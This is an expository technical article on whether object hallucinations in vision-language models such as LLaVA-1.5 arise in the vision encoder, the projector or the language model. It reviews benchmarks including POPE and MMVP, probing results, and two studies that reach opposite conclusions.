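# Whether object hallucinations in vision-language models come from the vision encoder, the projector or the language model

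## The three components and what it means to blame one

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most open models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a projector (also called the connector) maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model generates the answer. An object hallucination occurs when an answer or caption wrongly indicates that an object is in the image. The wrong answer alone does not show which part failed, and researchers studying closely related models have blamed each of the three.

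### A photograph passes through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the evidence concerns LLaVA-1.5, an open model that *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It joins two existing networks, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, with a small projector. For example, a user might show it a photograph of a living room with a sofa and a side table and ask, "Is there a lamp in the image?"

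LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs one feature vector, called a patch token, for each patch. During training, CLIP learns to give matching images and captions similar vectors, using a separate summary vector, the class token, to represent the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 passes the 576 patch tokens to the projector instead of the class token.

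The projector has two layers. It converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings, one visual token per patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the whole path in three steps:

$$E_I = f_{\text{CLIP}}(I), \qquad E_A = A(E_I), \qquad X = [E_A; E_T]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $A$ is the projector, $E_A$ is the set of visual tokens, $E_T$ is the embedded text of the prompt, and $X$ is the full input to the language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters.

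The language model processes $X$ under a causal mask, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Since the visual tokens come before the question, their representations do not depend on the word "lamp" at any layer. The search for a lamp can begin only at the positions of the question, and the last position yields the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This order is conventional but not required. Some of the instruction often precedes the visual tokens, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes, and the first LLaVA was trained with the image placed before or after the question at random.

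Neo and colleagues also tested which visual tokens hold the information about an object. They replaced selected tokens with an average token and asked the model again whether the object was in the image. Replacing the tokens over the object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, turned 51% of the previously correct answers wrong. The rest stayed correct, even though the researchers had kept only images in which the model failed to identify the object when noise covered it in the image. This suggests that the encoder, which lets every patch attend to every other, had already copied some of the information about the object to tokens elsewhere.

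### Which parts learn, and when

LLaVA-1.5 learns in two stages. In the first, on 558,000 image-text pairs, only the projector's weights change. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first LLaVA, likens this stage to training "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". In the second, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, the projector and the language model change together. The encoder stays frozen throughout, as described in *Imp* (2024), a paper on compact models, so wrong answers during training never change its weights. Because LLaVA-1.5's encoder has the same weights as CLIP's, experimenters can test it on its own.

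Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from Alibaba, has the same three parts but lacks that separation. Its developers trained the vision encoder from scratch, first with CLIP-style pre-training, then with alignment to language, then with end-to-end fine-tuning, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a stage that trains all three parts on visual questions. The resulting encoder is adapted to one particular language model and can't be treated as a stand-alone CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL also takes images at their native resolution, and its projector compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 by 896 pixel image has 4,096 patches and reaches the language model as 1,024 visual tokens.

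The components are even harder to separate in Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes additional projectors that take features from three levels of the encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model. Detail that the main projector drops can still reach the language model through these additional projectors, so blaming "the projector" no longer identifies a single place where the detail was lost.

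### False alarms, misses and how POPE counts them

If the living room has no lamp and the model answers "Yes", the error is a false alarm, also called an object hallucination. If there is a lamp and the model answers "No", the error is a miss. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, although their rates can be quite different. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) counted them separately for one model and found 453 false alarms in 1,500 questions about absent objects (30%) and 63 misses in 1,263 questions about present ones (5%).

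The widely used benchmark POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks only questions of this form. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators have labelled 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each photograph. Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. A model that always answers "Yes" is therefore right 50% of the time, but its F1 score is 66.7, because F1 combines its 50% precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) with its 100% recall (the share of present objects that receive a "Yes"). The original LLaVA answered "Yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions and had F1 scores between 67 and 69, barely higher than always answering "Yes" would give. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, whose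 training included many more questions with short answers, scores between 84 and 87.

The difficulty of the test depends on which absent objects it names. Random sampling picks from all the labelled objects that the photograph lacks. Popular sampling picks the absent objects that appear most often in the dataset. Adversarial sampling picks the absent objects that most often appear in photographs with the objects that are present. If the dataset labelled lamps, for example, a lamp would be a likely choice for a photograph of a room with a sofa and no lamp.

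The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, fell from 88.7% under random sampling to 81.4% under popular and 74.4% under adversarial sampling, while its recall stayed near 94%. Almost all of the loss therefore came from false alarms, whose rate works out to about 16% under random and 45% under adversarial sampling. All three settings used the same photographs and differed only in which absent objects were named.

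POPE can miss a considerable loss of visual detail, so a good score is weaker evidence of careful vision than it looks. When *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model, accuracy fell by only about 3%. This result does not justify the paper's view that the benchmark hardly needs vision, because random deletion leaves about a quarter of the tokens over any sizeable object, and the neighbouring tokens may carry some of the same information.

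The usual measure for free descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and the other gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Neither penalizes a caption for leaving out an object. CHAIR scores also depend strongly on the wording of the prompt and the length of the caption. When Li, Du and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description".

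### Three meanings of "the source"

Someone who calls the encoder or the language model the source of an error may mean that this part lost the information, so no later step could tell whether a lamp was present. They may instead mean that improving the part would remove the error, or that it has a bias that lets an observer predict which objects the model will invent. All three uses of "source" are reasonable, but they may not identify the same part.

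Suppose the side table in the photograph holds a slim white vase and no lamp, but the model answers "Yes" when asked whether there is a lamp. If the encoder, at 336 pixels, gives the vase the same patch tokens that it would give a small lamp, it has lost the information needed to tell them apart. The bias towards "Yes" may still lie in the language model. Researchers call the answer that a language model favours from text alone its language prior. Text that mentions a sofa and a side table makes a lamp likely, and visual tokens that convey the same furniture can have a similar effect. Next to a kitchen sink, the same ambiguous shape might have led the model to answer "No". An encoder with finer resolution would separate the vase from the lamp. Further training of the language model to answer "No" on weak evidence would also correct this answer, but the model would then miss some real lamps.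 If the encoder did separate the two shapes and the projector then merged them, the information would be lost in the projector instead, while the answer and the bias would stay the same.

Published findings divide along the same lines. On the side of bias, Li, Du and colleagues found that in four models between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects, averaged over images, belonged to the ten most frequent kinds in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with one. COCO supplied many of the images behind these models' instruction data, and in LLaVA, training on that data changed the projector and the language model but not the encoder. This makes the language model a plausible source of the bias but does not prove that it is the source, because objects common in COCO are also common in other photographs, and CLIP's training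 images may share the imbalance. A bias toward "Yes" also doesn't mean that the model ignores the picture. *Contrast Where It Matters* reports false alarms in which the model's attention went to a misleading region of the image, which in the living-room example would be the vase.

In their paper on LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues report that hallucinated details in long descriptions became much rarer when they raised the input resolution to 448 pixels, although they give no rate. Many researchers had attributed such hallucinations to errors in the training text. The paper's explanation is that a model learns to hallucinate when its training descriptions contain more detail than it can resolve at its input resolution. On this account, the tendency to hallucinate is in the trained weights, even though the remedy is a sharper image. On POPE, the 13-billion-parameter version gained only 0.2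 to 0.5 points of F1.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the question of lost information a precise form. In a representation failure, the model never encoded the visual evidence needed for the right answer. In a utilization failure, it encoded the evidence but did not use it successfully. They write $\varphi = 1$ when the internal representations hold enough evidence for the right answer, and ask for

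$$\mu = P(\varphi = 1 \mid \text{error}),$$

the share of errors that are utilization failures. They estimate that it is well over half in two models, for questions about colour, material and shape.

These two terms do not correspond to the three components. A representation failure can begin in the encoder or in the projector, and how a failure is classified depends on where the investigator tests for the evidence. If the evidence is present in the patch tokens but absent from the visual tokens, a test on the encoder will find it and a test on the language model's input will not. False alarms add a difficulty that questions about colour do not have. The evidence that a lamp is present sits mainly in a few tokens, but the evidence that no lamp is present is that none of the tokens shows one, so it is less clear what it would mean for a model to have encoded the lamp's absence.

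Researchers cannot observe $\varphi$ directly, so they usually train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal vectors to find out what it can extract from them. For the lamp, they would train the probe to distinguish vectors from photographs with and without lamps, then apply it to photographs on which the model answered wrongly. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the result is evidence about $\varphi$ but not proof, whether the probe succeeds or fails. The probe may succeed by using a spurious cue, such as a sofa if most of the lamps in its training photographs stood beside one, or it may fail to extract evidence that is there.

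A readout is any method that extracts information from a representation. Probes are one kind, cosine similarity between an image vector and a caption vector is another, and a language model is a third. Different readouts of the same encoder can give widely different results. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, on pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or the right of another. CLIP, which compares the class token with the caption, matched both photographs correctly in 1.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. The encoder had kept the positions in a form that CLIP's own readout could not recover, so the failure of one readout does not show that the encoder lost the information.

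A successful probe can also prove less than it seems to. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained linear probes on the encoders of six models to detect altered images. On images where the models' answers barely responded to alteration, the probes' accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which the answers changed. The paper infers that the models fail to pass the information on to the output. But a probe can detect that an image has changed without detecting the fact that the question asks about, and some of the unchanged answers may still have been correct.

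Even a trustworthy probe would show only where the information was, not which repair would work. Veikherman and colleagues increased the language model's attention to the region of the object in question, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it had found none. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error. But three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained, and the change to the language model also corrected some errors that, judging by the probe, came from the representation.

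## Image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically

Much of the case against the vision encoder goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which Tong and colleagues published in January 2024. They used the term "CLIP-blind pair" for two visibly different images to which CLIP gives nearly the same embedding. They reasoned that CLIP must have encoded at least one of the two ambiguously, and that a language model that depends on CLIP for its information about the image would inherit the ambiguity.

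To find these pairs they needed a measure of visual difference that did not come from CLIP. They used DINOv2, a vision encoder that learns from images alone, without captions. In ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, two large image collections, they searched for pairs that satisfy

$$\cos\big(g_{\text{CLIP}}(I_1), g_{\text{CLIP}}(I_2)\big) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(g_{\text{DINOv2}}(I_1), g_{\text{DINOv2}}(I_2)\big) < 0.6,$$

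where $g(I)$ is the single vector with which an encoder summarizes a whole image. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The rule therefore picks images that lie within about 18 degrees of each other for CLIP but more than 53 degrees apart for DINOv2.

Tong and colleagues then inspected the pairs and wrote questions about details that CLIP seemed to overlook, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each image.

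Because of this search, MMVP consists of image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically. It can show how well a model handles such pairs, but not how often CLIP fails to distinguish ordinary photographs. It also somewhat favours other encoders, since the pairs were selected for CLIP's failures rather than theirs.

### Scores on MMVP

A model gets a pair right only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing between two options each time would give 25%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which puts their accuracy by pair between 91% and 96%. Of the models Tong and colleagues tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than 25%. GPT-4V scored 38.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%.

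The low scores could also have come from the language model, for example if it tended to choose whichever option came first. Tong and colleagues tested this on GPT-4V, which scored 40.3% when they swapped the two options and 37.3% when they replaced the letters before the options with numbers. They concluded that the errors came from the vision encoder and not from the language model or its alignment with the encoder. The controls rule out a strong dependence on the order and labels of the options, but they would not detect a language prior about what objects usually look like. A language model biased towards butterflies with open wings would choose "open" wherever the word appeared in the question.

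### Nine visual patterns

The main evidence that the errors pass from the encoder to the language model is a correlation. Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for general patterns in the MMVP questions, and it found nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context
- color and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
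- text
- viewpoint and perspective

CLIP cannot answer questions, so a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, has it match two images with two descriptions. The benchmark uses some of the original questions, reworded as short descriptions, and a few new ones, with 15 image pairs for each pattern. Ten CLIP-type models averaged between 19% and 39%. The larger ones did clearly better only on colour and state. On the presence of specific features, the pattern closest to object hallucination, none of the ten matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs.

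Tong and colleagues then compared CLIP's score on each pattern with the scores of question-answering models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP as their encoder. They took this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over into the larger models.

The data are too limited to support strong conclusions. With 15 pairs per pattern, a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting such scores individually. The original results include two versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 that differ in input resolution, 224 or 336 pixels. The first matched 8 of the 15 colour pairs and the second only 3, while on viewpoint the first matched 2 and the second 5. Across all nine patterns, the correlation between the two versions works out to 0.21. Since two versions of one encoder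 agree so little about which patterns are hard, the correlation of 0.87 between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 may owe a good deal to chance. Having only nine patterns also makes the margin of error wide. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.93.

A high correlation may also arise because some patterns are harder than others for any system, whatever its encoder. Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not disclosed, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72 with CLIP, slightly higher than InstructBLIP's. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's limitations affect some closed models too, but patterns that are hard for any system would produce the same figures. The correlation for GPT-4V was only 0.31.

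When CLIP fails to match images with descriptions, the cause may be its text encoder rather than its image encoder, because its score depends on both. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much a smaller CLIP model's text representation changes when a caption is altered. The original and altered captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 when the relation was changed and 0.943 when a colour was changed. If two descriptions are represented that similarly, CLIP could fail to match them to the right images even if its image vectors were very different.

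### Other models with the same frozen encoder

Li, Koh and Du questioned whether similar embeddings imply missing information in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (2024), which they later extended as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. Their central result is the comparison of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on left and right, mentioned above.

Its photographs come from What'sUp, a benchmark by Kamath and colleagues with 820 pictures of household objects in controlled arrangements. One picture might show a toy dog to the left of a table, and another might show the same dog to the right. Each pair of objects appears in every arrangement, so it doesn't help a model to have learned that cups are usually on tables rather than under them.

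In the first half of the benchmark, CLIP's embeddings of the left and right photographs in a pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.995, well above the threshold for MMVP. When Li, Koh and Du asked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 to answer "left" or "right", it was correct on both photographs in 98.1% of these pairs. The 93.2% given earlier comes from their other scoring method, which compares the probability the model assigns to "Yes" for each caption. CLIP's 1.9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing independently on each photograph because it chose the same caption for both photographs in roughly 94% of the pairs. That share follows from its 1.9% on pairs and its accuracy of about 49% on single photographs.

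Li, Koh and Du tested explanations other than how each model reads the image. LLaVA-1.5 had seen about 13,000 training examples that mention left or right, so they fine-tuned CLIP on the same data, with its image encoder frozen. The fine-tuned CLIP matched 2.0% of the pairs. Replacing its text encoder with a much stronger one, converted from a large language model, gave 1.0%. Adding captions with left and right swapped, to teach the model to reject them, raised that to 2.9%. CLIP's text encoder is weak, but improving it was not enough to match most of the pairs.

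They also tested two other models that use a frozen encoder, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V, and the results varied widely. On pairs in which one object is in front of or behind another, LLaVA-1.5 answered 97.1% correctly, LLaMA-3-V 41.2% and Phi-3-V 13.7%. Someone who had tested only Phi-3-V could easily have concluded that CLIP does not encode depth. The wording of the question also affected the scores, and Li, Koh and Du used the wordings that gave the best results. This is reasonable for showing that a model can extract the information, but it makes the scores a poor guide to everyday performance.

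A language model doesn't always extract more information from an image encoding than CLIP's own matching score does. On EqBen-mini, another test with similar images, CLIP matched 40.0% of the pairs correctly, while LLaVA-1.5 matched 32.9%. The encoder held usable information here that LLaVA-1.5 failed to turn into right answers.

### The class token and the patch tokens

Two images with a similarity of 0.995 can still be easy to tell apart, partly because cosine similarity can hide a difference that another readout would find. Li, Koh and Du give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), whose cosine similarity is 0.989. Subtracting 11 from every entry leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A network can learn to remove the common part and amplify the rest.

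The other part of the answer is that CLIP computes its score from the class token, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) explains that CLIP's training pushes an image's class token away from the captions of other images. The class token therefore has to encode whatever distinguishes one captioned image from another, and captions rarely depend on which side of a table an object is on. Li, Koh and Du cite a count by Kamath and colleagues in which prepositions for such positions made up less than 0.22% of a large set of web captions.

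The patch tokens have no such target. Training shapes them only through their contribution to the class token, and they can keep local detail that the class token leaves out.

Li, Koh and Du tested how much this matters by retraining two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same data and the same frozen encoder. Both used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The version that received the patch tokens, as usual, scored 68.9% on the left/right pairs, while the version that received only the class token scored 8.7%. The second version also had a projector and a large language model that could learn to read its input, so CLIP's cosine score can't be the only reason for CLIP's failure. The class token seems to hold little usable information about left and right in these photographs, while the patch tokens hold a lot.

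Tong and colleagues therefore compared the wrong vectors when they selected image pairs for MMVP. They chose pairs with nearly identical class tokens, but LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch tokens instead. Similar class tokens don't show that the patch tokens are similar, let alone that they lack the detail in question.

The left/right test is, however, unusually easy to pass with patch tokens. They reach the language model in a fixed order, row by row, which reveals where each patch was. If the encoder marks some patches as "dog" and others as "table", the language model can work out their relative positions. Token order doesn't help it tell whether a dog is facing left, or whether a shape on a side table is a vase or a lamp, because those details depend on what the encoder recorded within a few patches. The result proves that images with similar summaries can have very different patch tokens,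 but it does not prove that the patch tokens hold every detail that MMVP tests.

Other work also finds useful information outside the summary. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proposes a method that computes the cosine similarity between every word of a caption and every patch of the image, then trains a small network to judge from the resulting map whether the caption and image match. The word for an object often has a low similarity with the patches that show it, so a fixed rule that relied on high values would miss the object, but a trained network can learn how the word and patches are related.

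Giving the model the question also makes a difference. Li, Koh and Du trained LLaVA-1.5 to produce a single vector, much as CLIP does, and compared it with the captions by cosine similarity. This model matched 30.0% of the MMVP pairs when the prompt included the question, and 9.3% when the prompt was only an instruction to represent the image. Some of the drop may have come from using a prompt unlike those in training. But it makes sense that a model would summarize an image better when it has the question, and CLIP encodes the image without it.

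### What remains of the case against the encoder

The gap between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B is smaller on MMVP. Li, Koh and Du converted the questions into captions for CLIP, which correctly matched 14.0% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.0% when they compared the probability it gave to the answer "Yes" for each caption, and 25.3% when it answered the original questions. Its accuracy on single questions suggests that it was not just guessing in the second test, although 25.3% is about what guessing would give, and Tong and colleagues described most of their models as performing below chance.

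Li, Koh and Du give that accuracy for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives it for GPT-5. Together with the score by pair, it determines how many of the 150 pairs a model got entirely right, half right and entirely wrong:

| | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (expected) | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
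| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21 | 122 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38 | 109 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 116 | 31 | 3 |

The two images in a pair normally share a question but have opposite answers, so a model that gets only one right has usually given the same answer to both. LLaVA-1.5 did this in 109 pairs. It changed its answer in the other 41 and got both images right in 38 of them, which would almost never happen by guessing. Even CLIP got both right in 21 of the 28 pairs where its answer changed. LLaVA-1.5 therefore tells the images apart in about a quarter of the pairs.

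LLaVA-1.5 sometimes gives the same answer for both images in a pair even though its output probabilities reflect the difference between them. Li, Koh and Du scored the models again under a weaker rule. A model only had to favour the first answer more strongly for the first image than for the second, even if it preferred the same answer for both. Chance is 50%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% and CLIP 64.0%. If LLaVA-1.5 detects the difference in some pairs and is right by luck in half of the rest, its score implies that it detects the difference in about 47% of pairs. In roughly a fifth of all pairs, then, the visual difference moved the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer.

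Those errors look like utilization failures, and changing how the language model's output is decoded can correct some of them. Li, Koh and Du tried a decoding method that gives more weight to how the image changes each word's probability. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 25.3% to 31.3%. Tong and colleagues had reached the same score with the 13-billion-parameter version by adding DINOv2 features to CLIP's. The similar gains from changing the decoding and changing the visual features suggest that no single component causes all of the errors.

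For about half of the pairs, though, LLaVA-1.5's output shows no sign of the visual difference. The encoder may have lost the detail, as originally claimed, but the projector may have lost it, or the language model may have received it but not used it. Neither paper's results can distinguish between these possibilities, because both papers test the patch tokens only through the output of a complete model.

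Later models do much better. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 70.7% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o and 66.7% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-5 reaches 77.3% by pair, still well below the human volunteers. Researchers still use MMVP to study hallucination, and *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), for example, follows the original scoring. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, since some papers, such as *ESC* (2026), also report accuracy by question, which is 87.7% for GPT-5.

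The rise in scores shows that current systems can answer questions about these pairs, but not which component limited the earlier ones. Better encoders are one possible explanation. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, which was not used to select the pairs, but it also has a much larger language model than LLaVA-1.5 and was trained very differently. OpenAI and Google have not published their models' encoders. The questions have also been public since January 2024, so some may be in the training data.

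MMVP is also only loosely related to object hallucination. Most of its questions are about the direction, state or number of objects that are present in the image, and its scoring does not separate false alarms from misses. If only one image of a pair contains a feature, a model that answers "Yes" for both images gets the same zero as a model that answers "No" for both. To test whether CLIP can tell that a whole object is absent, researchers have instead had it match captions to the photographs in POPE.

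Tong and colleagues' results suggest that errors on MMVP and POPE have partly different causes. They tested the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP at the same resolution and with the same number of visual tokens. The original LLaVA scored 6.0% on MMVP and 50.1% on POPE, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and 85.9%. The two models differ in the projector, the language model version and the training data. Those changes removed most of the POPE errors with the same encoder, so it cannot have lost the evidence needed to answer those questions. LLaVA-1.5 still got three quarters of the MMVP pairs wrong.

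## Testing the encoder and the language model separately

One way to find the faulty component is to test each one separately. Two papers did this with the components of LLaVA-1.5, using questions from POPE, and reached opposite conclusions about the encoder and the language model. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributed the hallucinations to the encoder and the projector, and not to the language model. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributed them to the language model, and not to the encoder.

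Both papers report tests of CLIP without the rest of the model, with almost the same accuracy (83.33% and 83.01%). Jing and colleagues took their result as a sign that CLIP itself hallucinates, while Ren and colleagues took theirs as a sign that CLIP detects objects reliably.

### A list of objects in place of the image

To test the language model alone, Jing and colleagues replaced the photograph with a list of the objects that COCO's annotators had labelled in it, and gave the model this list along with the POPE question. For the living room, the list would include a sofa and a side table, and the question would be whether there is a lamp. They tested both the original Vicuna and the tuned version inside LLaVA.

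They ran a similar test on QA-VisualGenome, a benchmark they built from photographs with detailed annotations. Its questions are about attributes, such as whether a dog is red, and relations, such as whether the dog is standing on a table. In this test, the text included the annotated attributes and relations as well as the objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and input | POPE random | POPE adversarial | Attributes | Relations |
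|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, image | 87.42 | 85.13 | 64.67 | 67.57 |
| Original Vicuna-7B, text | 92.67 | 93.00 | 57.23 | 79.50 |
| LLaVA's Vicuna-7B, text | 100.00 | 99.67 | 68.29 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, image | 91.33 | 84.33 | 55.99 | 56.40 |
| LLaVA's Vicuna-13B, text | 99.67 | 99.33 | 75.41 | 84.30 |

The tuned language models made almost no errors on POPE when given text. Jing and colleagues concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the encoder or the projector, and they marked the language model as free of hallucination in their overview of the three components.

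The result is evidence against a simple version of the language-prior explanation. Even when adversarial sampling picked an absent object that often appears with the listed ones, the model almost never answered "Yes". So when the model has clear evidence of what a room contains, the presence of a sofa and a side table is not enough to make it report a lamp.

But the test is very easy. COCO's labels supply both the list and the answer key, so the model only has to check whether a word is on the list. Labelling mistakes can't lower its score either. If the annotators overlooked a lamp, the lamp is missing from the list and the official answer is "No". A model given the photograph instead would lose a point for correctly reporting the lamp.

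Reading a list of words is also a different task from reading visual tokens. With a photograph, the language model has to find the lamp among 576 vectors that aren't word embeddings. In their own tests of the projector, Jing and colleagues found little similarity between projected image features and the embeddings of matching captions. A language model could read every list perfectly and still fail to use good evidence in the visual tokens. Anyone relying on the text test would attribute that failure to the encoder or the projector, because the test replaces both and also changes the language model's task.

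The results on attributes and relations don't fit the conclusion about the language model. On relations, the tuned 7B model did worse with correct text (63.2%) than LLaVA-7B did with the image (67.57%). The original Vicuna-7B scored 79.50%, so LLaVA's training seems to have made the language model considerably worse at this task. On attributes, correct text raised accuracy by less than four points.

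Most of these errors were "Yes" answers to questions about something false. If half of the questions describe something true, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the tuned 7B model accepted nearly every true statement, but also 63% of the false attributes and 73% of the false relations. These tests used no encoder or projector. The text never stated that the dog was not red, which may have made "No" harder to infer, but the lists for POPE didn't state which objects were absent either. The language model's near-perfect results with text apply only to questions about whether an object exists.

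Three results for the original Vicuna-13B, which the table above leaves out, are probably copying errors. Jing and colleagues give the same accuracy, 87.90%, for POPE random, attributes and relations, with F1 scores of 89.15, 89.15 and 89.25. Their other POPE accuracies with text input all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 300, but 87.90% does not. This doesn't affect the tuned models' scores, but nobody can use these entries to judge how LLaVA's training changed the larger language model.

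### CLIP's choice between two captions

To test the encoder, Jing and colleagues picked one present and one absent object for each photograph and put each into the sentence "There is a/an [object] in the image". CLIP matched the photograph with the right sentence in 83.33% of cases under random sampling, 87.30% under popular sampling and 86.00% under adversarial sampling. It scored 61.57% on attributes and 60.22% on relations, where guessing would give 50%.

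CLIP did worst under random sampling, which is odd because random sampling normally gives the easiest questions. The sample may be too small to draw a conclusion from this. With one comparison per photograph, POPE has at most 500 comparisons in each setting, so the margin of error is at least three points either way.

An example in the paper shows how the test probably worked. For one photograph, CLIP gave a probability of 0.1848 to the sentence that a bird is in the image and 0.8154 to the sentence that a bed is. There was no bed in the photograph, but LLaVA also reported one. The two probabilities add up to one, apart from rounding, so they apparently showed only which sentence matched the image better, and could not both be high or both be low.

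This choice is easier than a single yes-or-no question because CLIP only has to rank the present object above the absent one. If its similarities for present and absent objects follow normal distributions with the same spread, 83% accuracy on these choices corresponds to about 75% on single questions with the best possible threshold. A direct comparison with LLaVA's accuracy on POPE therefore overstates how well CLIP does.

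Even so, LLaVA did better under random sampling, with 87.42% for the 7B model and 91.33% for the 13B model. Jing and colleagues suggested that LLaVA's training partly corrects CLIP's hallucinations, but that training leaves the encoder unchanged. Apart from lucky guesses and inferences from the rest of the scene, LLaVA's extra correct answers must therefore come from information in the patch tokens that CLIP's matching score missed, as was the case for left and right.

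The bed example suggests that it is more useful to ask how often CLIP and LLaVA make the same mistake. If the encoder caused most hallucinations, most of CLIP's errors should be on questions that LLaVA also gets wrong. Overall accuracies can't show whether this is so.

### CLIP on the questions LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong

Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in POPE random, on COCO photographs, and tested CLIP on them. For each question, they used the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the photograph and of the text "A photo of a [object]" to decide whether the object was present. CLIP's accuracy was 83.01%, its precision 83.71%, its recall 98.33% and its F1 score 90.43%. Because CLIP was right on most of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong, they concluded that the encoder had detected the objects and that the fault lay elsewhere.

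The paper doesn't report how many of LLaVA-1.5's errors were false alarms and how many were misses, but the four scores determine the proportions. Take "present" as the positive class, and let $p$ be the share of the questions whose object is present, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. CLIP's errors are the present objects it rejected and the absent objects it accepted:

$$p\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right] = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

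With the reported values, the bracket equals 0.208 and the right-hand side 0.170, so $p$ is about 0.82. In other words, about 82% of LLaVA-1.5's errors were misses. A set of 512 questions, divided as follows, reproduces all four scores to the second decimal:

| LLaVA-1.5's error | CLIP: present | CLIP: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss (object present) | 411 | 7 | 418 |
| False alarm (object absent) | 80 | 14 | 94 |

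Always answering "present" would get 418 of the 512 questions right, or 81.6%. CLIP got 425 right, only seven more.

The 94 false alarms are the object hallucinations the paper was meant to explain. CLIP rejected only 14 (15%) of these absent objects and made the same mistake as LLaVA-1.5 on the other 80. The test therefore gives very little support to the claim that the encoder is correct when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates an object.

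It doesn't show that the encoder lacked the evidence, either. CLIP classified 21 objects as absent and was right about 14 of them, although fewer than a fifth of the objects in the set were absent. So its similarity score carried some information about these photographs.

The result depends on the threshold, the similarity above which an object counts as present, which Ren and colleagues do not state. The recall of 98.33% suggests that it was low. A higher threshold would have rejected more objects, both absent and present, so only results at several thresholds could show how well CLIP separates the two. A threshold chosen to maximize accuracy on these questions would be low, because most of the objects are present.

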